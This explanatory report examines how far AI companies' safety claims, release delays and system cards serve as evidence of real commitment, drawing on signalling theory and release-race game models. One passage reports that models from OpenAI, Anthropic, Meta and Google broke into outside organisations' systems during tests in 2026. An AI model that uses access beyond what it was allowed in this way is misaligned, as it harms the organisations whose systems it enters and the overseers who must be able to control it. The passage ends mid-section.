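# AI companies' reputations for safety: release schedules, press coverage and the evidence of commitment

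## What is a reputation for safety, and who judges it?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems say these systems could do great harm, and they ask governments, customers and the public to trust them with the danger. Outsiders see only when products ship, what the companies publish about them and what newspapers report, so they cannot easily tell whether the companies deserve that trust. A company's reputation for safety is what a given audience believes, mostly from such evidence, about how much the company will give up to reduce the risks of its models.

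On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in an essay that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He called the delay "very substantial" for an industry in which the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Some readers believed him. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* described a company "putting the brakes on its own AI development". Others saw publicity from a firm that had listed its shares eleven days earlier. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer asked how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the pause had happened, since none of them had seen the original date.

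The public facts fitted both readings, and knowing whether Amodei was sincere would not have decided between them. A year earlier Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, had judged that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". He was answering David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", who had accused Clark of regulatory capture, meaning the use of regulation to hold back competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, granted that Amodei's concern might be genuine but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race he wanted to slow. Because a company can cut corners under a sincere executive or pay for excellent tests under a cynical one, the definition above depends on what a company will give up, not on what its leaders feel.

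### The companies

Claims about safety came before the products. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its stated mission was to develop AI to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing to earn a return for investors. It later took on investors and released ChatGPT.

Dario Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 over safety concerns, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Distances Itself From Trump Administration*, and founded Anthropic in 2021 with six other former OpenAI researchers. He had pioneered GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). As the blogger Dubach describes the founders' argument, powerful AI will arrive whether or not careful companies build it, so careful companies should be among the leaders. They can then compete on safety and push their rivals to improve theirs, which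 Amodei calls a "race to the top".

This strategy depends on reputation, because rivals will copy a safety measure only if they see it win recruits, customers or good press. It also gives Anthropic an unusually strong motive to look safe, whatever it does in private. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that a company racing to the top also spurs the others to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that such a company could set a good example from second place.

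This report also discusses three other companies. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, began in London in 2010 as DeepMind, and Google bought it in 2014. Meta, the owner of Facebook, became known for models that anyone could download, and now also builds a line named Muse. Musk started xAI in March 2023. Anthropic had not yet released a Claude model at that point, as the forum post *was anthropic that strategically incompetent* notes.

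No label attached to these companies can substitute for evidence. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed between July and September 2026 that one of their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at its time. Because that level keeps changing, people drafting laws usually set a threshold based on the number of calculations used in training, which determines which developers the law covers. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean commentary on the November essay, reports a complaint by Sacks that Anthropic was lobbying for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Leading models take about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, so a threshold of 10²⁵ would also cover much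 smaller developers.

Pretraining is the first stage of building such a model, when it learns from a very large amount of text and other data. This stage produces the model's weights, a set of numbers, and anyone who steals the weights has the model. Further training then shapes how the model behaves. Alignment is the effort to make that behaviour match what people want. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the word covers keeping to human values as well as following the user's instructions and intentions. The two conflict whenever a user wants help with something harmful.

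A delay in training a model is different from a delay in releasing it, and news coverage can confuse the two. Amodei's essay described both kinds. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. The company had also postponed the launch of some models it had already built because its safeguards against misuse were not yet strong enough. The headline of Nolan's article referred to a pause in the "release" of the next model, although the text described a delay in training, so someone who read only the headline could have assumed the model was already finished.

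A system card is a company's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, usually published at launch. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", and points out that a long report can still be incomplete.

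A safety framework is a company's written policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, describes two of the policy's levels as they stood in mid-2025. A model at the lower level, ASL-2, might give instructions for making a biological weapon, but not reliably and in no more detail than a web search. A model at ASL-3 could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge to make or use one. If a model reached ASL-3, Anthropic had to protect it better against theft and block dangerous answers. If it could not do so at once, it had to weaken the model on purpose or postpone the launch. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, which it was free to do because a company that makes this kind of promise also applies it and may amend it.

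Restricted release means giving a model only to selected users and citing risk as the reason. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding security flaws in software. It gave access to about 40 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, and expanded this to about 150 in June, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026).

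### Investment, practice and message

Much of the disagreement over whether a company "takes safety seriously" comes from confusing its safety investment, its safety practice and its safety message. Safety investment is the staff, computing power, money and time a company devotes to making its models safe. Safety practice is what the company does to a model before and after release, including which tests it runs, what it does when the model fails one, whom it lets use the model and how it watches for misuse. The safety message is what the company says about its investment and practice in launches, essays, interviews, policies and filings.

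Alder, an invented company, has a thousand technical employees, fifty of whom work on safety. Those fifty test each new model for six weeks, and if a model gives real help with biological weapons, Alder holds it back until they have fixed the fault. Alder promises on its website that safety comes first.

Suppose Alder hires fifty more safety researchers to work on problems that may matter in five years. Its investment has doubled, but the next model goes through the same tests under the same rule, and its website is unchanged. Now suppose the team, the budget and the six weeks of testing stay the same, but a competitor announces a launch and Alder's managers release a model that has failed the weapons test, intending to fix it later. Alder's practice has become much worse, though its figures for staff and testing time are the same. In a third case, only Alder's message changes, because its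 chief executive publishes a widely read essay on the dangers of AI.

A newspaper reader would notice the essay at once and might hear of the hiring. The reader would probably not learn of the failed test unless the company reported it in the system card or an employee leaked it, even though it bears most directly on whether the model on sale is dangerous.

Real announcements mix investment, changes of practice and message. On 30 November, Nolan reports, Amodei said that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards and was moving more than 100 others, which is investment. The company would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable, which is a change of practice. The essay, with its proposals for legislation, is message. In it, Amodei suggested that the law should require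 a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which is longer than Anthropic's own. "Restraint" and "publicity" can both be fair descriptions of such a package, because they describe different parts of it.

A company can also change its practice while saying little about it. According to an account relayed by Infobae, Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round worth billions of dollars, but he ordered more tests. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less powerful than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. The delay was small, and the story comes partly from Amodei, who called the decision "painful", but it does concern a specific model and a specific fear. An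 outsider who saw only the launch date could not have distinguished the decision from an ordinary scheduling delay.

### The audiences

A company can have different reputations for safety with different audiences, and these can contradict one another. Early in 2026 the US Department of Defense asked Anthropic to drop its bans on the military using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. On 27 February the president directed federal agencies to suspend their use of its technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic presented its refusal as a defence of principle at a cost of billions of dollars in revenue, while analysts at Fudan University saw the same bans as the core of a carefully built brand.

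Employees see the most, including the planned dates, the test results and who overruled whom, though often only for their own part of the company. They can object, leak, protest or resign. Recruits know far less, but the companies compete hard for them, and they can turn one down with little to lose. Amodei says that when candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that almost every time those companies then "become much more interested" in it. thezvi, who quotes him, objects that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has reason to name the practice whether or not it mattered. If it didn't, the rival is misled about what recruits want.

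Customers judge a company's safety by using its product. They find out what a model refuses to do, how often it fails and what it costs, and they can buy elsewhere if they are dissatisfied. Amodei told Big Technology that most of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from other companies that built its models into their own products. These buyers may see a safeguard as a defect. Amodei has said that biologists joke about how strict Anthropic's biological safeguards are and that rivals sometimes use this strictness to win sales (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*).

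Investors get documents that carry legal penalties for false statements, and they can buy shares, sell them or withhold money. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay to pretraining "for more than a month" in its prospectus of 26 October, among the risks to the business. The public heard of it five weeks later as an act of responsibility. The developer who writes Tech Trenches distrusts the essay but believes, because of the prospectus, that Anthropic did postpone something.

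Lawmakers and officials can demand documents and summon executives, so they could learn more than they usually do. They also meet the lobbyists, so they can compare what a company asks for in private with what its chief executive writes in public. They can pass laws and cancel contracts, but they do not all judge a company the same way. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar responded to the November essay by renewing their call for a ban on superintelligent AI, according to the news aggregator Semblen in *Anthropic delays training of next AI model*.

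Journalists work from launch documents, interviews, leaks and court papers. They cannot inspect a model's training, but they can ask questions that a company finds hard to ignore. For example, according to KTVU, Google did not disclose its model's break-ins, which dated from May 2026, until September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal.

The public depends on the press for nearly everything it knows about AI companies beyond its own use of a chatbot, and much of the press doesn't cover stories of this kind. A day after Amodei's essay appeared, Semblen had found coverage of the training delay in 8 of the 37 national outlets it follows. People who do form a view can stop using a product, vote or protest. Nolan reports that on the day of Anthropic's stock-market debut, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters, calling for a ban on using AI models to build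 more capable successors. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company, though the coalition's members share many of Anthropic's stated fears.

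## When does a company's safety claim count as evidence?

Outsiders who judge AI companies face a problem that economists have studied since the 1970s, in which one party to a deal knows something the other needs to know and may gain by misrepresenting it. George Akerlof analyzed the problem using the market for used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so buyers will pay only an average price, and the owners of good cars won't sell at that price. The market can end up with only bad cars, according to *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' explanation of the work behind that year's prize in economics.

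If customers, recruits and lawmakers can't tell a careful AI company from a careless one, the careful company pays for its tests and delays and gets nothing back for them. Its competitors also lose out because, as Brundage points out in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, they want to know that others are taking precautions so that they don't have to cut corners to keep up.

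Michael Spence, who shared the prize with Akerlof, showed that an honest party can make itself believed by taking a visible action that a dishonest party would not find worthwhile. His main example was education. Employers cannot see how productive an applicant will be, but they can see a degree. If capable people find studying easier, a long enough course will be worthwhile only for them, and employers can justifiably pay graduates more. Economists have since applied the idea to companies, which may pay dividends to show investors that they are profitable, as the Nobel Prize website notes in *A. Michael Spence*.

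In Spence's model, a degree works as a signal even if students learn nothing useful. Similarly, an AI company could reveal its commitment to safety by delaying a release for a long time, even if it ran no tests during the delay. Excellent tests would reveal nothing about its commitment if every rival would have run them too.

### A worked example

Suppose two companies are each about to release a model. Only one is committed to safety, and outsiders don't know which. A reputation for safety would be worth $120 million to either company, and each can try to win it by delaying its release. A month's delay costs the uncommitted company $50 million in lost sales. The committed company loses the same $50 million, but it spends the month on safety work that it values at $30 million, so its net cost is $20 million.

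Suppose outsiders grant the reputation to any company that delays for at least a certain time. To earn it, the uncommitted company will delay for up to 2.4 months (12 ÷ 5), and the committed company for up to 6 months (12 ÷ 2). If outsiders require a delay between 2.4 and 6 months, only the committed company will comply, so they can infer that a company that delays that long is committed.

Now suppose the uncommitted company falls behind. Its model is not good enough to sell well, or it lacks the computing power to serve many customers, so it loses only 1.5 for each month of delay. It will now wait up to 8 months, while the committed company still gives up at 6. Outsiders can no longer tell the two apart by how long they delay, because the uncommitted company can match any delay the committed one will accept. If outsiders insisted on 7 months, only the uncommitted company would wait that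 long. The table shows what each company gains or loses if it delays and wins the reputation, compared with releasing on time without it.

| Delay | Committed (2 a month) | Uncommitted (5 a month) | Uncommitted and behind (1.5 a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | +8 | +2 | +9 |
| 4 months | +4 | −8 | +6 |
| 7 months | −2 | −23 | +1.5 |

So an observer needs to know both how long a company waited and how much a company that did not care about safety would have lost by waiting. Companies have good reason to keep quiet about the facts that would settle the second question, such as late chips or a disappointing model. The example also assumes that outsiders can see the delay, but they may never have known the original date, as with Anthropic's training delay of November 2026.

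The test can also fail a committed company. If the company is short of cash and a month's delay would cost it 15, it will release on time and look careless. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) raises this difficulty for AI developers in general. They can send signals that require little sacrifice without changing their behaviour much, but signals that require a large sacrifice may make them uncompetitive.

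### Cheap talk

Suppose that, instead of delaying, a company announces that it puts safety first. Either company can say this without giving anything up, and gains 12 if people believe it. Both will therefore say it, so a sensible listener learns nothing from it. Economists call such statements cheap talk.

Cheap talk can still inform people when speaker and listener want the same thing. In Rosenstock's example, one player sees how a coin has landed and tells a second player, who then guesses. If both win a prize when the guess is right, the first has no reason to lie. But an AI company wants the public to think it is careful whether or not it is. Rosenstock concludes that declarations of ethical commitment cannot by themselves signal ethical intent, because to do so they would have to correlate reliably with ethical behaviour among the companies that make them.

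A company's repeated safety claims may count as weak evidence even when they are cheap talk. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They class private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk, but still expect officials who stress the same goals year after year to shift a listener's estimate of US intentions a little. A sentence in a prospectus also deserves more belief than the same sentence in a podcast, because false statements in a prospectus can carry legal penalties.

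Long documents used to be some evidence of commitment, because writing a good one took knowledge and effort. Generative AI has made that much easier, as *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* observes of the material that job candidates and entrepreneurs submit. The same is presumably true of safety reports. A report of several hundred pages is no longer proof that anyone worked hard on it, although what a company admits in it may still harm the company.

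### Four kinds of costly signal

In October 2023 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner on how governments and AI companies can make their intentions believable. The paper divides costly signals into four kinds. Scholars of international relations already knew two, sunk costs and tied hands, and the political scientist Quek added installment costs and reducible costs in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020). The kinds differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether its later conduct changes that cost.

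| Kind | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, once or repeatedly | No | Sustained verification, or tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
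| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, the sender can earn some of the cost back | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

A company that publicly promises to test every model ties its hands, because it will look bad if it skips the tests. The promise binds the company only to the extent that its audience would notice skipped tests and object. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if doing so seemed to benefit the country. Customers may likewise forgive an AI company for skipping tests if they get a better model sooner.

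A company can't recover the money it has sunk into a testing laboratory, whatever it does next. The laboratory may show that the company cares about test results, but it doesn't make ignoring them any more expensive. Patell and Guest think sunk costs are a poor way for a state to show restraint, because an aggressive state has even more to gain from its rivals' trust than a restrained one and will spend just as much to win it. In the worked example, suppose the uncommitted company wants a reputation for safety to head off a law that would restrict it and not its competitor. The reputation might then be worth 30 to it. Even at a cost of 5 a month, it will now delay for up to 6 months, as long as the committed company will, so there is no longer a separating range. Installment costs have the same weakness, because the company must also pay them however it behaves.

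Reducible costs look more promising. A company that builds an interpretable model pays its engineers at the start, but it recovers part of the money if it uses what they learn, for instance to find faults sooner. A company that never intended to look inside its models recovers nothing, so the same investment costs it more. Spence's theory requires this difference. Patell and Guest suggest another version for states, in which a government puts assets in escrow and loses them if it breaks its commitment. Quek's experiments give some support to this ranking. All four kinds of cost made a sender more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low.

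CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will suffer a penalty if it backs down. That describes tied hands well, but it leaves out Spence's comparison between senders. A large penalty can still prove little if every sender would accept it. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* does warn that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional.

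Signals also go out of date. The standard models assume that a sender's intentions stay fixed, but Patell and Guest object that both the people in charge and their aims change. A company that made a real sacrifice four years ago may now have new investors, new managers and a much larger business to protect.

### GPT-4's system card and the unreleased Claude

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied their scheme to two AI companies. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, released with the model in March 2023, described the safety problems that GPT-4 raised and what the company had done to reduce the harm. The CSET authors wrote that researchers who wanted to understand the model's risks thought well of the card, but that it did less to convince a wider audience that OpenAI was committed to safety.

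*Decoding Intentions* argues that ChatGPT overshadowed the system card, OpenAI's report on its safety testing of GPT-4. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT four months earlier as a fairly inconspicuous "research preview". It ran on GPT-3.5, a less advanced model already in wide use among OpenAI's customers, which is presumably why the company saw no need to publish equally detailed safety tests. The launch alarmed OpenAI's rivals into hurrying. OpenAI was also criticised over copyright, the working conditions of its data labellers and how easily users could get round its safety controls. *Decoding Intentions* concludes that actions never meant to reveal intent can overshadow a deliberate signal. Rosenstock makes much the same point, that companies do not get to choose which of their actions other people treat as informative.

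The card had a further weakness that the authors did not dwell on. Writing it took staff time and meant admitting some faults, but a company with little interest in safety could have done the same. Spence would therefore not have expected the card to distinguish companies that cared about safety from those that did not.

Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022 but did not release the chatbot until another company had put out something similarly capable. The CSET paper credits the delay as a signal that Anthropic was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. It classes the lost revenue as an installment cost, because Anthropic could not offset the loss later. According to the paper, Anthropic aimed to promote norms for the industry, not to win a larger share of the market.

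Amodei said in February 2026, on a podcast hosted by the investor Nikhil Kamath, that delaying Claude's release had lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him as calling the decision "very commercially expensive". He had worried that a release would start an arms race and leave too little time to build the systems safely. Then "someone else did", and Anthropic released Claude, but he said that "probably the world gained a few months".

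The account is plausible, but it comes from the person with the most to gain from it, and it describes the loss in hindsight. Spence's test depends on what a company expected to lose when it made the decision. Few people in 2022 foresaw how popular a chatbot would be, and OpenAI itself launched ChatGPT as a preview. Anthropic was young and had no consumer business, so a company in its position might have expected to lose little by waiting, even with no commitment to safety. The delay is therefore some evidence of commitment, but weaker than the size of the eventual loss suggests.

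Other critics doubt that the delay slowed anything down. In an online discussion among people who follow AI safety, one suggested that OpenAI developed ChatGPT in large part because someone there had seen or heard about an impressive demonstration of Claude. If so, Anthropic's unreleased model helped to start the race that Anthropic was trying to avoid. The critic gave this a probability of about 30%. Someone else replied that OpenAI chose to launch, and that a model competitors only hear about speeds up the field less than one the public can use. But a rumour can still help a competitor a lot, because knowing that something is possible is often most of what it needs to learn.

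If the leak did happen, it is evidence that the delay was less useful, but very little evidence that Anthropic was insincere, because a company can make a real sacrifice for a precaution that fails.

### The dispute between Altman and Toner

Toner, one of the paper's three authors, was CSET's director of strategy. Since 2021 she had also sat on the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI, and the paper's comparison favoured that company's rival. Altman met her to complain a few weeks before the board dismissed him in November 2023. The New York Times saw an email he wrote to colleagues about it. According to Futurism's summary of the newspaper's account, Altman reprimanded Toner and said that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection regulator, was investigating the company over a data breach.

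Altman then tried to get Toner off the board, according to The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*. A source told Charles Duhigg of the New Yorker that Altman had set directors against one another to do it, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. Toner and three other directors dismissed Altman instead. Employees threatened to leave en masse, Altman returned within five days, and Toner resigned. The following May, Fortune (2024) reported on an interview in which she accused him of repeated dishonesty.

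Altman's complaint had some basis, since the paper did compare OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic. But it was written for policymakers, and it used Anthropic's delay as an illustration without claiming that OpenAI had broken a rule. In a comment reproduced by Willison (2023), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern called the paper a pretext for removing Toner. Gwern argued that without her, Altman would have had a temporary board majority, enough to appoint friendly directors and keep control permanently.

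If Altman meant what he wrote, he thought a few pages about his company's safety record were dangerous enough to justify a fight with one of its directors. That would suggest that a reputation for safety is worth a good deal to a leading AI company, at least while a regulator is watching it. If Gwern is right, the quarrel was about who controlled the board and doesn't show how much the reputation was worth.

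### Policies that drift away from practice

Signalling theory assumes that a company knows whether it cares about safety and decides what to show. But a company's conduct can also differ from its claims without anyone intending it. *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, explains how this happens. Organisations set up offices, plans and procedures partly because governments, professions and the public expect them to. These formal structures bring legitimacy and resources, but following them strictly often interferes with daily work. Organisations therefore keep the structures and let the work proceed more or less independently, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Decoupling lasts because managers avoid close inspection and assume that everyone is acting in good faith.

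An AI company can have a safety framework, a review committee and a head of safety, all staffed by people who believe in the work, while its executives set the launch date based on what a competitor is doing. The invented company Alder still had its safety staff, its tests and its promise when its managers released the model that had failed, and this could have happened without anyone there telling a lie.

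James Westphal and Edward Zajac (2001) studied decoupling among American companies that had announced plans to buy back their own shares, a case where outsiders can count the results. Some companies didn't carry out their plans, and this was more likely when top executives had more power over the board. The fight over OpenAI's board therefore matters beyond the personalities involved, because if directors can't overrule a chief executive, a written policy depends on the chief executive's willingness to follow it.

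Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012) described how a policy can also fail when people follow it faithfully but what they do has little connection with its purpose. An AI company's policy would fail this way if the company ran every test in its framework but the tests could not detect the danger that mattered.

A published policy is weak evidence of commitment until someone can name a launch that it changed. The brief postponement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be such a case, if Amodei's account is accurate.

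### True statements, chosen carefully

Researchers who study greenwashing have examined how companies mislead people without saying anything false. Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell (2011) define greenwashing as disclosing good news about a company's environmental or social record without fully disclosing the bad. Christopher Marquis, Michael Toffel and Yanhua Zhou (2016) measured the practice in 4,750 listed companies from 45 countries. For each company, they compared the share of environmental impacts it reported on with the share of its total environmental damage that those impacts caused. For example, a manufacturer that publishes figures for eight of its ten kinds of impact looks 80% transparent, even if those eight cause only 20% of the damage.

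The most damaging companies practiced less selective disclosure than others, especially in countries where they faced more scrutiny and stronger international norms. The authors took this as a sign that scrutiny restrains the practice.

Safety reports can be selective in the same way, and critics of AI companies have coined "safetywashing" for work or products that a company passes off as safety progress. A company can describe eight tests that its model passed and leave out two that worried its staff without writing a false sentence. Marquis and his colleagues could measure what companies left out by putting a monetary value on each kind of pollution and adding the values up. An outsider would find omissions from a safety report harder to measure, because there is no agreed unit for adding the risk that a model helps a terrorist to the risk that it breaks into someone's network. Without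 one, nobody can work out what share of the total risk a system card covers.

Punishing selective disclosure can also backfire. In Lyon and Maxwell's economic model, activists audit companies and penalise those that have disclosed only part of what they know. Under some conditions companies respond by disclosing less, because a company that publishes nothing can't be accused of leaving something out. If critics search an AI company's system cards for admissions and ignore competitors that publish less, the company has a similar reason to publish shorter cards.

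## How does competition over release dates affect caution?

A company with a nearly finished model can release it now or keep working on it. More work improves the model and gives staff time to find faults and build safeguards, but a rival may release first and take the customers and the attention. Economists call this a preemption game, in which each player would prefer to wait but moves early because the other might. If AI companies are playing such a game, an early release is weaker evidence of a company's attitude to safety than it seems, because a company that wanted to wait may also have rushed.

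### Two companies, one launch each

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, sets out such a game for two companies. Both start work at the same moment, and each releases one model. Quality rises with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly towards a ceiling, and the harm the model does to society falls as quality rises. The first company to release gets a fixed share of the market, more than half, because users find it a nuisance to switch. A company that releases at time t earns

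e^(−rt) × v(q(t)) × s

where r is the rate at which it discounts later income, v is the value customers put on a model of quality q, and s is its market share.

In Qi's numerical example, the first company gets 70% of the market, and the discount rate is 10% per unit of time (the unit is arbitrary). Quality at time t is 1 − e^(−t), and customers value a model at exactly its quality. A company without a rival would release at time 2.40, when a little more quality no longer makes up for the wait. By then, its model would have reached 91% of the maximum quality.

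Now suppose two companies both plan to release at 2.40. They would split the market and earn 0.36 each. But if one released a moment earlier, it would take 70% of the market and earn 0.50. Its rival can work this out too and will plan to release earlier still. The undercutting stops only at 0.38, when quality is 32% of the ceiling, so low that a company earns the same 0.21 whether it releases first or lets its rival go first and then takes its time.

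A planner who weighed the value to customers against the harm to society would release at 2.64, only slightly later than a company with no rival would. The race, rather than the companies' indifference to harm, therefore causes nearly all the damage in this example.

I would not lean on that last result, and neither should a regulator.

Qi's argument depends on the assumption that harm falls as quality rises. That is reasonable for a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes with more training, but a model that gets better at biology or hacking may become more dangerous. Qi also treats quality as a single number, so the companies in the game cannot improve the product while skimping on safeguards, which is what critics fear most.

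By the equations in Qi's paper, one company should release early and the other should wait until time 2.40. Qi concludes instead that both release together at time 0.38, but in a tie each would get half the market and earn 0.15, while a company that let the other go first would earn 0.21. Competition still brings the first release forward, but in this game the second company has no reason to hurry.

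These figures come from a model and were not measured. Qi chose the 70% share for illustration, and the result is sensitive to it. If the first company got 55%, the same formula would put the first release at 1.05 instead of 0.38. Qi describes the paper, a preprint without peer review, as "preliminary and incomplete". It shows how rivalry could make reluctant companies rush, but not how often this has happened.

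### Which rules would help?

A minimum standard works best in Qi's game. If neither company may release a model below the quality reached at 2.64, neither can undercut the other by releasing earlier. Such a standard is hard to write, and Qi notes that the European Union has repeatedly missed its deadlines for the technical standards under its AI Act. A tax equal to the harm a model does would move the first release only from 0.38 to 0.78, because the company that went first would still win 70% of the market.

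Voluntary promises to wait until 2.40 would achieve almost as much as the standard, but only if rivals could see and punish a breach, because otherwise the promises would not be credible.

Qi claims that if a company must stop improving its model when it submits it for review, a compulsory waiting period will make it submit earlier to keep its place in the queue, and the public will get a worse model. The appendix doesn't support this. A fixed wait reduces the profits of leading and of following in the same proportion, so they are still equal at the same moment. The companies would submit the same model at the same time as they would without the wait, and it would reach the public later. Qi accepts that a delay raises the model's quality if companies may keep improving it during the wait.

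### When can rivals agree to be careful?

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, examined how competing companies could cooperate on safety in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They describe a collective action problem in which every company would be better off if all were careful, but each expects to gain by taking less care.

In their account, a company's decision whether to be careful depends on five things: how likely it thinks its rivals are to be careful, how much everyone gains if all companies are careful, how much a careful company loses when others are careless, how much a careless company gains when others are careful, and how bad the outcome is if no company is careful.

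An invented example shows how earnings and trust interact. Two companies earn 10 each if both are careful and 4 each if both rush. If only one rushes, it earns 12 and the careful one earns 2. Each company then earns more by rushing whatever its rival does, so trusting the rival to be careful gives it no reason to be careful too. Now suppose that liability law cuts the earnings from rushing alone from 12 to 9. Being careful becomes the better choice for a company that thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful. If the law also raises what a careful company earns against a rushing rival from 2 to 3, that threshold falls to one-half.

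A reputation for safety can matter among competitors as well as with the public. Askell and colleagues expected agreement between companies to be hardest when the leaders are close together, because a small cut in caution can then change who is ahead. They cite OpenAI's 2018 pledge to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did.

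They were also less sure than Qi that being first is an advantage. Later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and they often overtake it. The race may also never end. Companies that compete launch after launch can punish one that cheats, which helps cooperation, but they also always have a lead to defend.

### Would the fear of disaster slow them down?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that companies would not slow down even if a disaster would ruin all of them. In Tan's game, the first player to deploy AGI takes nearly everything, and a failure ruins both players no matter who caused it. Because each player faces the same disaster whether it leads or follows, the disaster doesn't affect its choice between the two. Making the disaster worse therefore doesn't postpone deployment, and only widens the range of cases in which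 players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Tan proposes holding the company that deploys liable and requiring the winner to share the prize.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). In their model, two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop, and either can pause and resume. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the companies' top speed. Once the leading company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. When the risk is low, both companies race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, but a slower pace is. In between, either can last, depending on what each company expects of the other.

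The two papers differ over what a pause achieves. In Tan's game it saves nobody, because the rival deploys anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's, risk depends on the most advanced model in existence, so a leader that pauses slows the growth of the danger, and its rival can see the pause and respond. They find that pacing becomes harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress until they deploy it, because a company that cheats can then build a larger lead before anyone reacts.

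The companies in the game-theory model care only about profit, but they still slow down if the risk is high enough. A chief executive who asks the whole industry to slow down may therefore be both sincere about the danger and acting in the shareholders' interest.

### What ChatGPT did to the race

Anthropic held back Claude in 2022, but OpenAI still released ChatGPT that November. Qi's game covers a single launch, so a company beaten to the market has nothing left to win and takes its time. Google instead planned to speed up its reviews of new AI products, the New York Times reported in January 2023. The game can't explain that response, because Google had a search business to protect and further launches to prepare for. Its situation fits the race without a finish that Askell and colleagues described.

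Qi cites the shrinking gap between OpenAI's models as evidence that competition speeds up releases, but pressure from competitors is a poor explanation because the gap shrank before they had caught up. GPT-3.5 came out 29 months after GPT-3, and GPT-4 only four months after that, in March 2023. The rival models on Qi's list, Gemini and Claude 3, came out nine and twelve months after GPT-4.

### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind?

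For some time, many people who follow AI safety believed that Anthropic would not advance the frontier. They thought it would build models as strong as anyone's for research but sell only second-best ones, so that its products would never force a rival to hurry.

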